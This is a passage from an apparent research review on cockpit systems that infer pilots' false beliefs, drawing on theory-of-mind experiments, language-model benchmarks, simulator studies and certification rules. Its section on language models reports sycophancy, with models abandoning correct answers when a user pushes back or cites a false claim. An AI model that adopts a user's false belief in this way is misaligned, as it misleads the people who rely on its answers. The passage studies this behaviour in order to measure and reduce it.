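Predicting people's actions is difficult even for other people. Li and colleagues had 50 observers watch recordings of people searching a simulated building for victims. The recordings paused whenever the rescuer had a choice to make, and the observers predicted what the rescuer would do next. They were right 56% of the time about whether the rescuer would treat a victim and 31% of the time about whether the rescuer would enter a room, although guessing would have given 50%.

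The rescuers thought aloud during the task, and the share of their remarks that might contain a false belief rose from 17.0% in the first half to 34.8% in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that the rescuers were forgetting which rooms they had searched. An observer cannot see someone forget, but in the cockpit version the system can observe what causes the false belief. Passing that version therefore would not show that the system could detect a false belief caused by forgetting or misreading.

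### ToMCAT

The rescue experiment was part of ASIST, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build software that helps human teams. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) describes another ASIST project, in which experimenters deliberately gave players a false belief. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft for 15 minutes. Players could leave numbered markers near rooms to inform their teammates. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim(s) here". The third player's legend swapped these meanings, and none of the players knew that the legends might differ.

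The researchers' program, ToMCAT, had to work out which player had the swapped legend. It used Bayesian inference to combine data on which victims had appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then placed. If a player saw a victim and put down marker 1, it became more likely that the player had the swapped legend. The program also allowed for the fact that players might be following the team's convention instead of the legend they had received.

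| Test | ToMCAT | Human observers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 missions, by cross-validation | 65% | Not tested | 33% |
| 12 further missions | 41% | 33% | 33% |

The result on the 52 missions is good evidence that the program can find a planted false belief from behaviour. The comparison with people is much weaker evidence because it covers only 12 missions, where 41% is about five correct answers and 33% is four. Someone guessing at random would get five or more right about 37% of the time.

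ToMCAT also had an easier task than a cockpit system would. It was told that exactly one player had the swapped legend, so it never had to determine whether anyone was mistaken and could not raise a false alarm about a team without a false belief. It had most of the mission to collect evidence, since the comparison with people used its answer after 13 minutes. In a mission that Soares and colleagues present as a success, it could have intervened after about 200 seconds, which is far too late for a pilot in a spiral.

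The program's errors came mostly from players who rarely used markers or gave them their own meanings. One player used marker 2 for rooms blocked by rubble, which the program treated as evidence of the swapped legend. A system could misjudge a pilot in the same way if the pilot acts for a reason it does not account for. ToMCAT did not use the players' conversation, which might have revealed the misunderstanding, and it never reported the false beliefs it found to anyone.

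### A robot that reports a change

Angelopoulos, Hellou, Vinanzi and three colleagues studied a robot that responds to a person's false belief. Their study grew out of a simulation described in Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi's *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*. The model in that simulation inferred false beliefs about as often as the researchers had made them occur, but matching the overall rate does not prove that each inference was right.

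For *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), 110 people took part online. Each saw a virtual room with a ball and a teddy bear, and then fog hid the room while the toys changed places. The robot asked whether to pick up the object on the left or the right first. Participants met one of four robots:

| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Belief and preference | Went to the chosen place, said that someone had moved the toys, and asked whether to take this one or go to the other |
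| Belief only | Said that the toys had changed places, then picked up the one in front of it |
| Preference only | Went to the chosen place and picked up whatever was there, without mentioning the swap |
| Neither | Went to the other place and picked up whatever was there, without mentioning the swap |

Participants rated both robots that mentioned the swap significantly higher for helping them understand what had changed (p ≤ 0.001 in each comparison). They also rated these robots' behaviour as more transparent, a score that combined how understandable and predictable it was with how well it matched their expectations. Asking about the preference as well made no significant difference to either rating. Participants most trusted the robot that considered only the belief, but the difference was significant only when compared with the robot that considered neither the belief nor the preference.

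Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a robot reduces false beliefs, but they measured participants' opinions of the robot rather than where participants thought the toys were. The experiment also lacked an important baseline, a robot that announces every change without modelling anyone's beliefs. That baseline robot would have said the same thing about the toys and might have earned the same ratings.

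Two worked examples of the model are closer to what a cockpit needs. In one, a user heard about the swap and sent the robot to the other location, and the model inferred that the user's belief had changed. In the other, a user ignored the explanation, and the model did not assume that hearing it had changed the user's belief. It kept treating the belief as false until the user could see the robot holding the wrong toy.

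### Whether language models separate belief from fact

A cockpit assistant built on a language model could listen to the pilot, which ToMCAT and the robot could not. But it would have to distinguish what the pilot believes from what is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this with very simple questions. A user states a belief, such as "I believe that the wings are level", and asks "Do I believe that the wings are level?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not the wings are level.

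The 2025 journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports tests of 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. All the models had trouble acknowledging a user's false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better with other people's beliefs. The project's *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard gives 80.7% for third-person questions and 54.4% for first-person ones. An assistant might therefore do better if its designers had it answer questions about what "the pilot" believes instead of replying directly to the pilot's "I believe" statements.

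Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found a likely reason for these errors. Models often check whether the claim is true when the question is only whether the user believes it. The researchers gave ten open-weight models the same kind of question with an added instruction about fact-checking. For false claims that began with phrases such as "I think" or "I am certain", accuracy changed as follows:

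| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

The models could therefore do the task much better than their first scores suggest, but their accuracy also depended on how confident the user sounded. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when the user was up to 80% confident, and dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points when the user was "100% confident". A pilot with an unrecognised illusion is likely to sound completely confident.

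Forbidding all fact-checking would be dangerous in a cockpit, because the assistant also has to detect when the pilot is wrong. Designers could have the assistant report separately what the pilot believes and what the data show, then compare the two answers. Neither study covers today's strongest models, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models.

### Whether language models go along with a false statement

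An assistant may also make the opposite mistake and adopt the pilot's false belief, which researchers call sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" made models change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool, among other sources. The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and another source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the one supported by the more trustworthy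 source.

This is encouraging for an assistant that receives instrument data through a tool, as long as the data are right. But when iced probes give a reading of 60 knots, the pilot may be correct even though the tool is the credible source. The experiment did not test that case, because in every conflict both the user and the source were wrong.

Less sycophantic models were also less likely to accept good information. In a comparison that included questions where the suggested answer was right, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. An assistant trained to resist a mistaken pilot might therefore also keep its first estimate when a working altimeter contradicts it. Tests should measure how often a model changes its answer when it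 should, as well as how often it does so when it should not.

The models followed the user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it, so hiding the assistant's estimate from the pilot would probably not make it more independent of the pilot's belief. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. A designer could therefore give the assistant the results of the sensor checks, for example that the airspeed reading has a 90% chance of being wrong.

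The scoring also needs care. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a test in which users contradict what an image shows, counts an answer as sycophantic only if it moves away from the truth and towards the user's claim. This rule would count an assistant as sycophantic if it dropped "right wing low" and agreed with the pilot that the wings are level, but not if it changed its answer to "attitude uncertain", which may be just as unhelpful.

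### Language models in aviation tests

Recent aviation tests measure abilities other than reasoning about false beliefs. *PilotBench* (2026) covers flight dynamics across nine phases of a standard airport circuit. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 12 language models acting as the monitoring pilot in 73 emergency tasks based on the handbooks of two light aircraft. A model could read instruments and set switches, and succeeded only if it reached every goal without breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs, and it succeeded in all three runs on 53.4% of the tasks.

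Some failures resembled those of human crews. One model misinterpreted an active electrical fire warning as "likely a latched warning from the event", much as crews have dismissed real stall warnings. An assistant that can misinterpret warnings cannot reliably judge whether a pilot's belief is false unless something else checks its reading of the instruments.

But the test contains no mistaken pilot. The flying pilot gives one instruction at the start and then does nothing. No published aviation test appears to plant a false belief in the pilot and score the assistant's response. Adding a false belief to this test would not be hard, because the twin-engine tasks already require the model to identify which engine has failed. The flying pilot could insist that the left engine had failed when it was actually the right. In a matching task, the pilot would be correct and an engine gauge would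 be faulty, so a model could not pass by always following the instruments.

### From the right belief to the right help

A system can identify a false belief correctly and still respond badly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that most tests for language models do not detect this. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is using that prediction to choose one's own actions well. They found open models that predicted well but chose their own actions poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors, which loses.

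A test should score whether a system infers the pilot's belief separately from whether it helps the pilot, because a system can do one without the other. It might correctly infer that a pilot in a steep bank feels level, but then block the pilot from pulling back on the stick and fail to level the wings. Auto GCAS, by contrast, has saved disoriented pilots without representing their beliefs.

Hellou and colleagues describe an experiment with 18-month-olds that offers a model for testing whether a system gives the right help. An adult puts a toy in one of two boxes, and someone moves it to the other. The adult then tries to open the original box and fails. If the adult had been out of the room during the move, the children opened the box that now held the toy. If the adult had watched the move, they helped open the original box, presumably because the adult wanted it open for some other reason.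 The right help depends on whether the adult saw the move, even though the adult does the same thing in both cases.

A hard pull in a steep, descending turn can serve the same purpose if one pilot pulls because they have not noticed the bank and another pulls to avoid a glider. A system that considers only the aircraft's attitude will respond identically to both and get one of them wrong. The test can therefore show whether inferring the pilot's beliefs improves the system's help, which the robot experiment could not show.

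### When beliefs are worth inferring

ASIST itself ran into this problem. Its tasks let teams do well without much social interaction, so the ability to infer beliefs had little to contribute, as Gurney points out. Gurney therefore asks when theory of mind is worth using in a conflict between two agents, and answers with a causal model, in which each variable depends on those that cause it. An agent starts to reason about the other's mind if

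a × information gap + b × (1 − solvability) + c × |skill ratio − 1| > threshold

The information gap is how far the two sides know different things. Solvability is how well the agent can work out the best action without considering the other's mind. The skill ratio is the agent's own reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the other's. The weights a, b and c say how much each part counts. Suppose, with invented values, that all three weights and the threshold are 1:

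| Situation | Information gap | Solvability | Skill ratio | Total | Infer the pilot's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive with almost no height left | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.65 | No |
| Hard pull in a steep turn, with height to spare | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Pilot and system have the same information | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Yes |

The first two answers are sensible, since the hard pull is the only case where the right response depends much on what the pilot believes. The last answer conflicts with Gurney's own principle that theory of mind is useful only when there is an information gap. Gurney acknowledges that multiplying by the gap would express the principle better, but keeps the sum because it is more flexible.

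After reasoning about another's mind, the agent decides whether to accept its inference. Clear signals and greater ability make acceptance more likely, while a complex conflict makes it less likely. Because Gurney counts high stakes as part of complexity, a system built this way would be less likely to rely on its inference as the danger grew. This might prevent some wrong interventions, but it could also leave a disoriented pilot without help.

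The model is still a proposal, and Gurney has not yet set its weights or tested it in simulation. It covers a single encounter and does not represent time, whereas a pilot's belief and the time left to correct it can both change within seconds.

Gurney and Riemer's group also disagree about what to measure. Gurney would train and score a system on how accurately it represents the other agent's mind, because people often act against what they know, which makes behaviour a poor guide to reasoning. Riemer and colleagues would score what the system does. The safety of a cockpit system has to be judged by what it does, since an accurate inference doesn't help a pilot who gets the wrong command. Gurney's measure is still useful after a failure, because engineers can use it to tell whether to repair the inference or the choice of response.

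## Testing pilot and system together

Testing whether a system helps requires a trial with a real pilot, because stories and recorded flights can only test whether it infers beliefs correctly. During the trial, the pilot needs to hold a known false belief at a known moment, in a setting where acting on that belief does no harm.

### Inducing a false belief

A moving simulator can produce the leans on the ground. For *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues, 2020), 18 airline pilots flew 36 short runs each in a simulator cabin on six hydraulic legs. The researchers told them that the experiment was about taking manual control after a period of automatic flight. A typical run went as follows:

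1. The autopilot flies while the pilot works on a distracting task on a tablet. Over 60 seconds the cabin tilts by 3.5 degrees, too slowly for the pilot to feel.
2. The attitude indicator and the outside view go black for 33 seconds, and the cabin stays tilted.
3. An alarm announces that the autopilot has disconnected. Two seconds later the cabin rolls back upright, this time fast enough to feel.
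4. The attitude indicator reappears, and the pilot has to roll the aircraft level immediately.

In most runs the display showed a bank in the direction of the roll the pilot had just felt, which taught the pilots to trust the sensation. In four runs it showed a bank in the opposite direction. Each pilot also flew four runs with a displayed bank but no motion, and four with cabin motion but level wings on the display.

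| What the pilot felt | What the display showed | First inputs in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| A roll one way | 30 degrees of bank the other way | 14 of 72 (19.4%) |
| No roll | 30 degrees of bank | 5 of 72 (6.9%) |
| A roll | Wings level | 0 of 72 |

The last row shows that the false sensation made pilots misread a display they were looking at, rather than simply react to what they felt. The middle row is just as important for anyone using this method, because it shows that pilots sometimes roll the wrong way without any illusion. About five of the 14 errors in the first row would probably have happened anyway.

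Pilots with more than 10,000 flight hours made as many errors as those with fewer than 5,000. Seven of the 18 pilots rolled the wrong way the first time the display contradicted the motion, but none did the fourth time. A pilot's first exposure is therefore by far the most informative, so a good trial needs many pilots. If an aid halved the error rate on first exposure from 40% to 20%, an experiment would need about 80 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

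An experimenter can induce mode confusion by changing the automation's mode while the pilot is busy and suppressing the alert. A pilot who misses the change still believes the old mode is active. Experienced pilots often miss such changes, but the experimenter still has to confirm that the pilot being tested did.

An autopilot can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) describes how this contributed to the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 near Jakarta in January 2021, which killed everyone aboard. The left engine's thrust fell while the right engine stayed at climb power. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel fully to the right, but the aircraft still rolled slowly left. When a bank warning surprised the crew, the wheel's position made them think they were banking too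 far right, so the flying pilot rolled further left.

Van den Eijkel had 20 airline pilots fly an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice in a simulator, with and without the autopilot. Using the autopilot made no significant difference to how soon they detected the engine failure, and its effect on how soon they detected the ice was only marginally significant. Pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected the problems significantly sooner. A test therefore can't rely on the autopilot to hide a fault and give every pilot a false belief.

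According to *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a review of research on pilots' thinking, many simulator studies of disorientation remove the attitude indicator. This makes disorientation easier to produce, but the setup is unsuitable for testing a system that has to resolve a conflict between the pilot and that instrument.

### Measuring what the pilot believes

A pilot may feel an illusion but not believe it, so the experimenter must also measure what the pilot believes, using a method independent of the system being tested. The best-supported method is to freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the displays and ask the pilot questions with checkable answers, such as which wing is low.

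*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compares such methods using 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies. In 85.5% of 152 studies, the standard freeze method, SAGAT, detected the difference in awareness that researchers had predicted. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM, in which researchers ask questions while the task continues, detected predicted differences in only 64% of studies. There is much less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results when repeated.

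A wrong answer can come from a false belief or from ignorance. A variant called QUASA helps tell them apart because it includes a question about how confident the person is. If the right wing is low, a pilot who is certain that it's the left has a false belief, while one who guesses "left" may have no view. QUASA has a shorter record, and it detected predicted differences in four of six studies.

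Pilots can also easily rate their own awareness after a run, but Moens and colleagues report that these ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. A pilot who doesn't recognise an illusion could give a very high rating. Eye-tracking measures correlated significantly with results from SAGAT or a variant in four of ten studies.

Freezing the simulation to question the pilot may correct the false belief under study. A pilot who has just had to say which wing is low will probably check the attitude indicator as soon as the displays return. The experimenter can avoid this by ending the run at the freeze and using other runs, without questions, to measure how the pilot flies.

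Measuring the sensation separately helps explain the results. Brink, Keramidas and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of significance for the ability of fighter pilots to visually indicate*, put 12 pilots in a centrifuge and had them set a luminous line to what felt horizontal. The pilots generally underestimated how far the cabin had tilted. If a motion model correctly predicts where a pilot sets the line, but the pilot still answers the freeze question correctly, the model is right about the sensation and the pilot has overcome it.

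### Scoring the system

A full trial includes every combination of a right or wrong pilot and right or wrong instruments:

| Trial | What the system should do | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wrong, instruments right | Correct the belief, or act in time | False beliefs detected; time to correction; crashes |
| Pilot right, instruments right | Leave the command alone | False alarms; wrong interventions |
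| Pilot right, instruments wrong | Defer and report that the data are doubtful | Wrong interventions; whether the pilot abandons a correct belief |
| Both wrong | Report that the data are doubtful | Commands based on the bad data |

To create the third kind of trial, the experimenter can freeze the reading sent to the system and the main display, while a standby instrument or the view outside shows the pilot the truth.

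*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* shows why such trials matter. In the experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those with no aid, particularly if the display gave commands or the type of icing was unfamiliar. A trial with only accurate information would have missed this harm.

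Average time to correction can mislead because it leaves out pilots who never recover. Suppose that six of ten unaided pilots recover in an average of 4 seconds and the other four crash. With an aid, the six still average 4 seconds, and the other four recover in 12 seconds instead of crashing. The average rises from 4 seconds to 7.2, so the aid seems to slow pilots down. The experimenter should report the crashes alongside the times, or give the share of all pilots who have recovered by each second.

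The share of alarms that are correct is also misleading if false beliefs are much more common in the trial than in flight. For the sensitive detector in the earlier example, only 15% of alarms were correct when one pilot in 100 was disoriented, but about 95% would be correct in a trial where half the pilots were. Trials should therefore measure the detection rate in runs where the pilot is disoriented and the false alarm rate in runs where the pilot is not. Designers can then combine the two rates with the expected frequency of disorientation in flight to estimate how many alarms would be correct.

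### A balancing experiment with AI assistants

*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) tested assistants first on simulated pilots and then on people. The task came from earlier experiments in which a blindfolded person lay strapped into a rotating device and tried to keep it balanced with a joystick. The device behaved like a pencil standing on its point, so any tilt tended to grow. Because the person was lying down, they could not use gravity to sense the direction of balance.

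The new experiment used a version on a screen, in which a disc of moving dots tilted according to

angular acceleration = 600 × sin(tilt) degrees per second squared

Half the dots jumped at random between frames. People could see how fast the disc was turning but had difficulty telling how far it was from upright. A tilt of more than 60 degrees counted as a crash. Without joystick input, a disc starting from rest at 15 degrees would crash in about 0.65 seconds.

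The researchers built 26 assistants. Some used reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from the physics of the task. Others imitated recordings of people. An assistant suggested a direction when the tilt exceeded 15 degrees, or when it exceeded 12 degrees and a separate program put the chance of a crash above 80%. They set the 80% threshold high because the program raised many false alarms.

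Six simulated pilots, trained on recordings of good, medium and bad performers, used each assistant for three 30-second runs. The researchers assumed that a simulated pilot would accept a suggestion 80% of the time and react in about 0.4 seconds. They took the 80% from studies of other kinds of advice because nobody had measured the acceptance rate for this task.

The researchers then selected five assistants for an experiment with 20 healthy adults who were not trained pilots. In the first session, each person balanced alone, then with arrows from an assistant, and finally watched the assistant balance and corrected it with the joystick. They used these corrections to retrain the assistants. About a week later, each person balanced alone again, then with a different type of assistant, and then with the retrained version of that assistant. Four people used each type in each session.

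The table shows total crashes for all six simulated pilots, who together crashed 123 times without help. The last column shows how many of the four people reported high or complete trust in the second session.

| Assistant | How it learned | Crashes with simulated pilots | Suggestions people followed | High trust, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-AIRL | Physics and recordings of skilled people | 37 | 51% | 0, then 1 |
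| SAC | Physics | 48 | 32–51% | 1, then 1 |
| DDPG | Physics | 55 | 53% | 0, then 1 |
| MLP | Imitating people of all skill levels | 91 | 32% | 2, then 1 |
| LSTM | Imitating skilled people | 125 | 32–51% | 2, then 2 |

With simulated pilots, the best assistant prevented 70% of crashes. But people followed only about 44% of suggestions, little more than half the assumed rate. If the benefit fell in proportion, the assistant would prevent about 38% of crashes, though the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple.

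The 44% figure is an estimate. Mannan and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the person moved the joystick in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds. Some people would have made the same movement without the suggestion, and others may have followed it too slowly to count.

In the first session, the three assistants that used reinforcement learning reduced people's crashes more than the two imitators did. After retraining, this advantage often disappeared or reversed. SAC-AIRL often helped people crash and sway less, especially after retraining, while DDPG tended to make them move faster.

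The evidence that the assistants helped people overall is weaker than these comparisons suggest. Mannan and colleagues calculated a score from each person's tilt, crashes, recoveries and joystick movements. In the second session, scores with an assistant that had not yet been retrained did not differ significantly from scores without help (p = 0.37). The researchers cite this as a sign that practice had not improved performance, but it also means that the assistants, taken together, made no measurable difference to the score in that comparison.

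People trusted the more effective assistants less. Before retraining, one of the 12 people using a reinforcement-learning assistant reported high trust, compared with four of the eight using an imitator. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). A plausible reason for it is that people disagreed with the reinforcement-learning assistants more often while watching them balance. Each person disagreed with DDPG an average of 132 times, and with each imitator about 28 times.

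Trust also failed to predict how often participants followed an assistant. They followed DDPG most, although none of them reported high trust in it before retraining. Overall, 70% preferred the retrained assistant and 15% the original, yet they followed the retrained one slightly less often. The preference may partly reflect familiarity, since the retrained version always came last. Ranking the assistants by questionnaire answers would have produced a different order from ranking them by crashes.

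The experiment's conditions were very different from those in a cockpit. Participants sat still in front of a screen, and many probably had no firm belief about the tilt, rather than a false one. The assistants always received the exact angle and speed, so the experiment could not test what happens when the person is right and the data are wrong.

*Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2024), a follow-up by two of the researchers, made the retraining much faster. A person practises with an assistant and then corrects it, and a laptop retrains the assistant in about 30 seconds. The paper demonstrates the method but has no new controlled trial. The person is deliberately disoriented while making the corrections. An assistant that learns from them may become easier to work with, but it could also learn the person's mistakes.

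### What a clean record can show

Even a perfect trial leaves some doubt about rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 72 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
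| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that a system wrongly takes control on fewer than one approach in 10,000, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 approaches without a single wrong takeover. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours in a simulator. One wrong takeover would raise the total needed to about 47,000 approaches. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system for fighters, made 1,670 clean recoveries in flight tests, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 560.

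A manufacturer could collect the approaches faster by running the system silently on airliners. If 100 aircraft each made four approaches a day, they would reach 30,000 in 75 days. The manufacturer would learn how often the system would have taken over wrongly, but not how pilots would have reacted.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the flights that matter. Thirty pilots flying 1,000 approaches each are not 30,000 independent tests of human behaviour. If none of the approaches includes two frozen vanes, even a million of them would provide almost no evidence about how the system responds to that fault. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong and know they will survive it.

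### Proofs that include the pilot

Formal verification can cover situations that trials miss. Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the pilot mathematically, then use a program to try to prove that no sequence of events in this model leads to a dangerous state. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) contrasts this with simulation, which tests only the scenarios that someone runs.

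Suppose a model tracks whether the autopilot is on, whether its disconnection warning works, where the pilot is looking, and whether the pilot believes the autopilot is on. A state is dangerous if the autopilot has been off for five seconds and the pilot still believes it is on. The program checking the model soon finds that this can happen if the warning fails while the pilot is reading a chart. The designers then add a second alert. If they assume that the two alerts never fail together and that a pilot notices a working alert within three seconds, the program can prove that the dangerous state is impossible.

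The proof covers every order and timing of events in the model, including combinations that nobody would think to stage. But it assumes that no common-cause failure silences both alerts, and that a pilot who hears an alert takes it in. Either assumption could be false, but both are easier to test than the broad question of whether the system is safe. For example, if all 300 pilots in a trial noticed the alert in time, that would show that fewer than 1% of similar pilots miss it under those conditions.

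Wang and Pinto consider the human part of such models much harder to build than the rest. Workload, trust and awareness affect what a pilot does, but researchers can't measure them directly and often disagree about how to define them. Safety analyses have also traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against technical faults, although operators make errors too.

The choice of logic can exclude false beliefs from a model. Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be "sound", meaning that everything the operator knows or infers is true. They acknowledge that real operators pick up incorrect beliefs with experience, but a model that meets this requirement cannot represent those beliefs as knowledge. To verify a system that corrects false beliefs, engineers need a model that represents belief separately from knowledge, as Ahrenbach's logic does.

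### What regulators accept as evidence

American and European regulators both have guidance on crew error under the number 25.1302. *Predictive Flightcrew HEA* (2024), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, gives a method for predicting such errors. The method covers wrong and omitted actions by a qualified crew in normal and abnormal conditions.

Manufacturers also put pilots through realistic scenarios. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* distinguishes evaluations, which mostly help to develop a design, from tests, which count towards certification and take place late in the programme with the authorities present. It notes that existing guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. This is a serious gap for a disorientation aid, because a company's test pilots may recognise an illusion or a faulty sensor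 sooner than most of the pilots who will use the aid.

The American rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires alerts to give the crew the information needed to identify a problem and decide what to do. Alerts must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur together.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS on the 737 MAX by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The tests did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack reading that could cause this movement, or the other alerts that the fault would set off.

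Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. On that basis, Boeing classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were. The crews on the two accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first accident, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

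In 2019, the NTSB issued seven recommendations and called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond. Congress passed legislation in December 2020. Once the FAA issues the required regulations, the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* will oblige the maker of a new airliner to show that it has used realistic pilot response times, supported by test data, analysis or another technical method. A neighbouring section, in force since December 2022, requires new types of airliner to have alerts that help crews set priorities, but exempts designs whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020.

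The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* reports that the agency now examines manufacturers' assumptions about pilots more widely, including assumptions about pilots' response times. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. If a system warns the pilot before it takes control, the warning has to come early enough to allow for a realistic response time.

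EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, to fit the European Union's AI Act. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal's publication to 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2), with guidance on assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

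In the proposed third issue of a separate concept paper, EASA extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, the method behind three of the five assistants that people tried in the balancing experiment. It also adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be in another place or not present at all during the operation.
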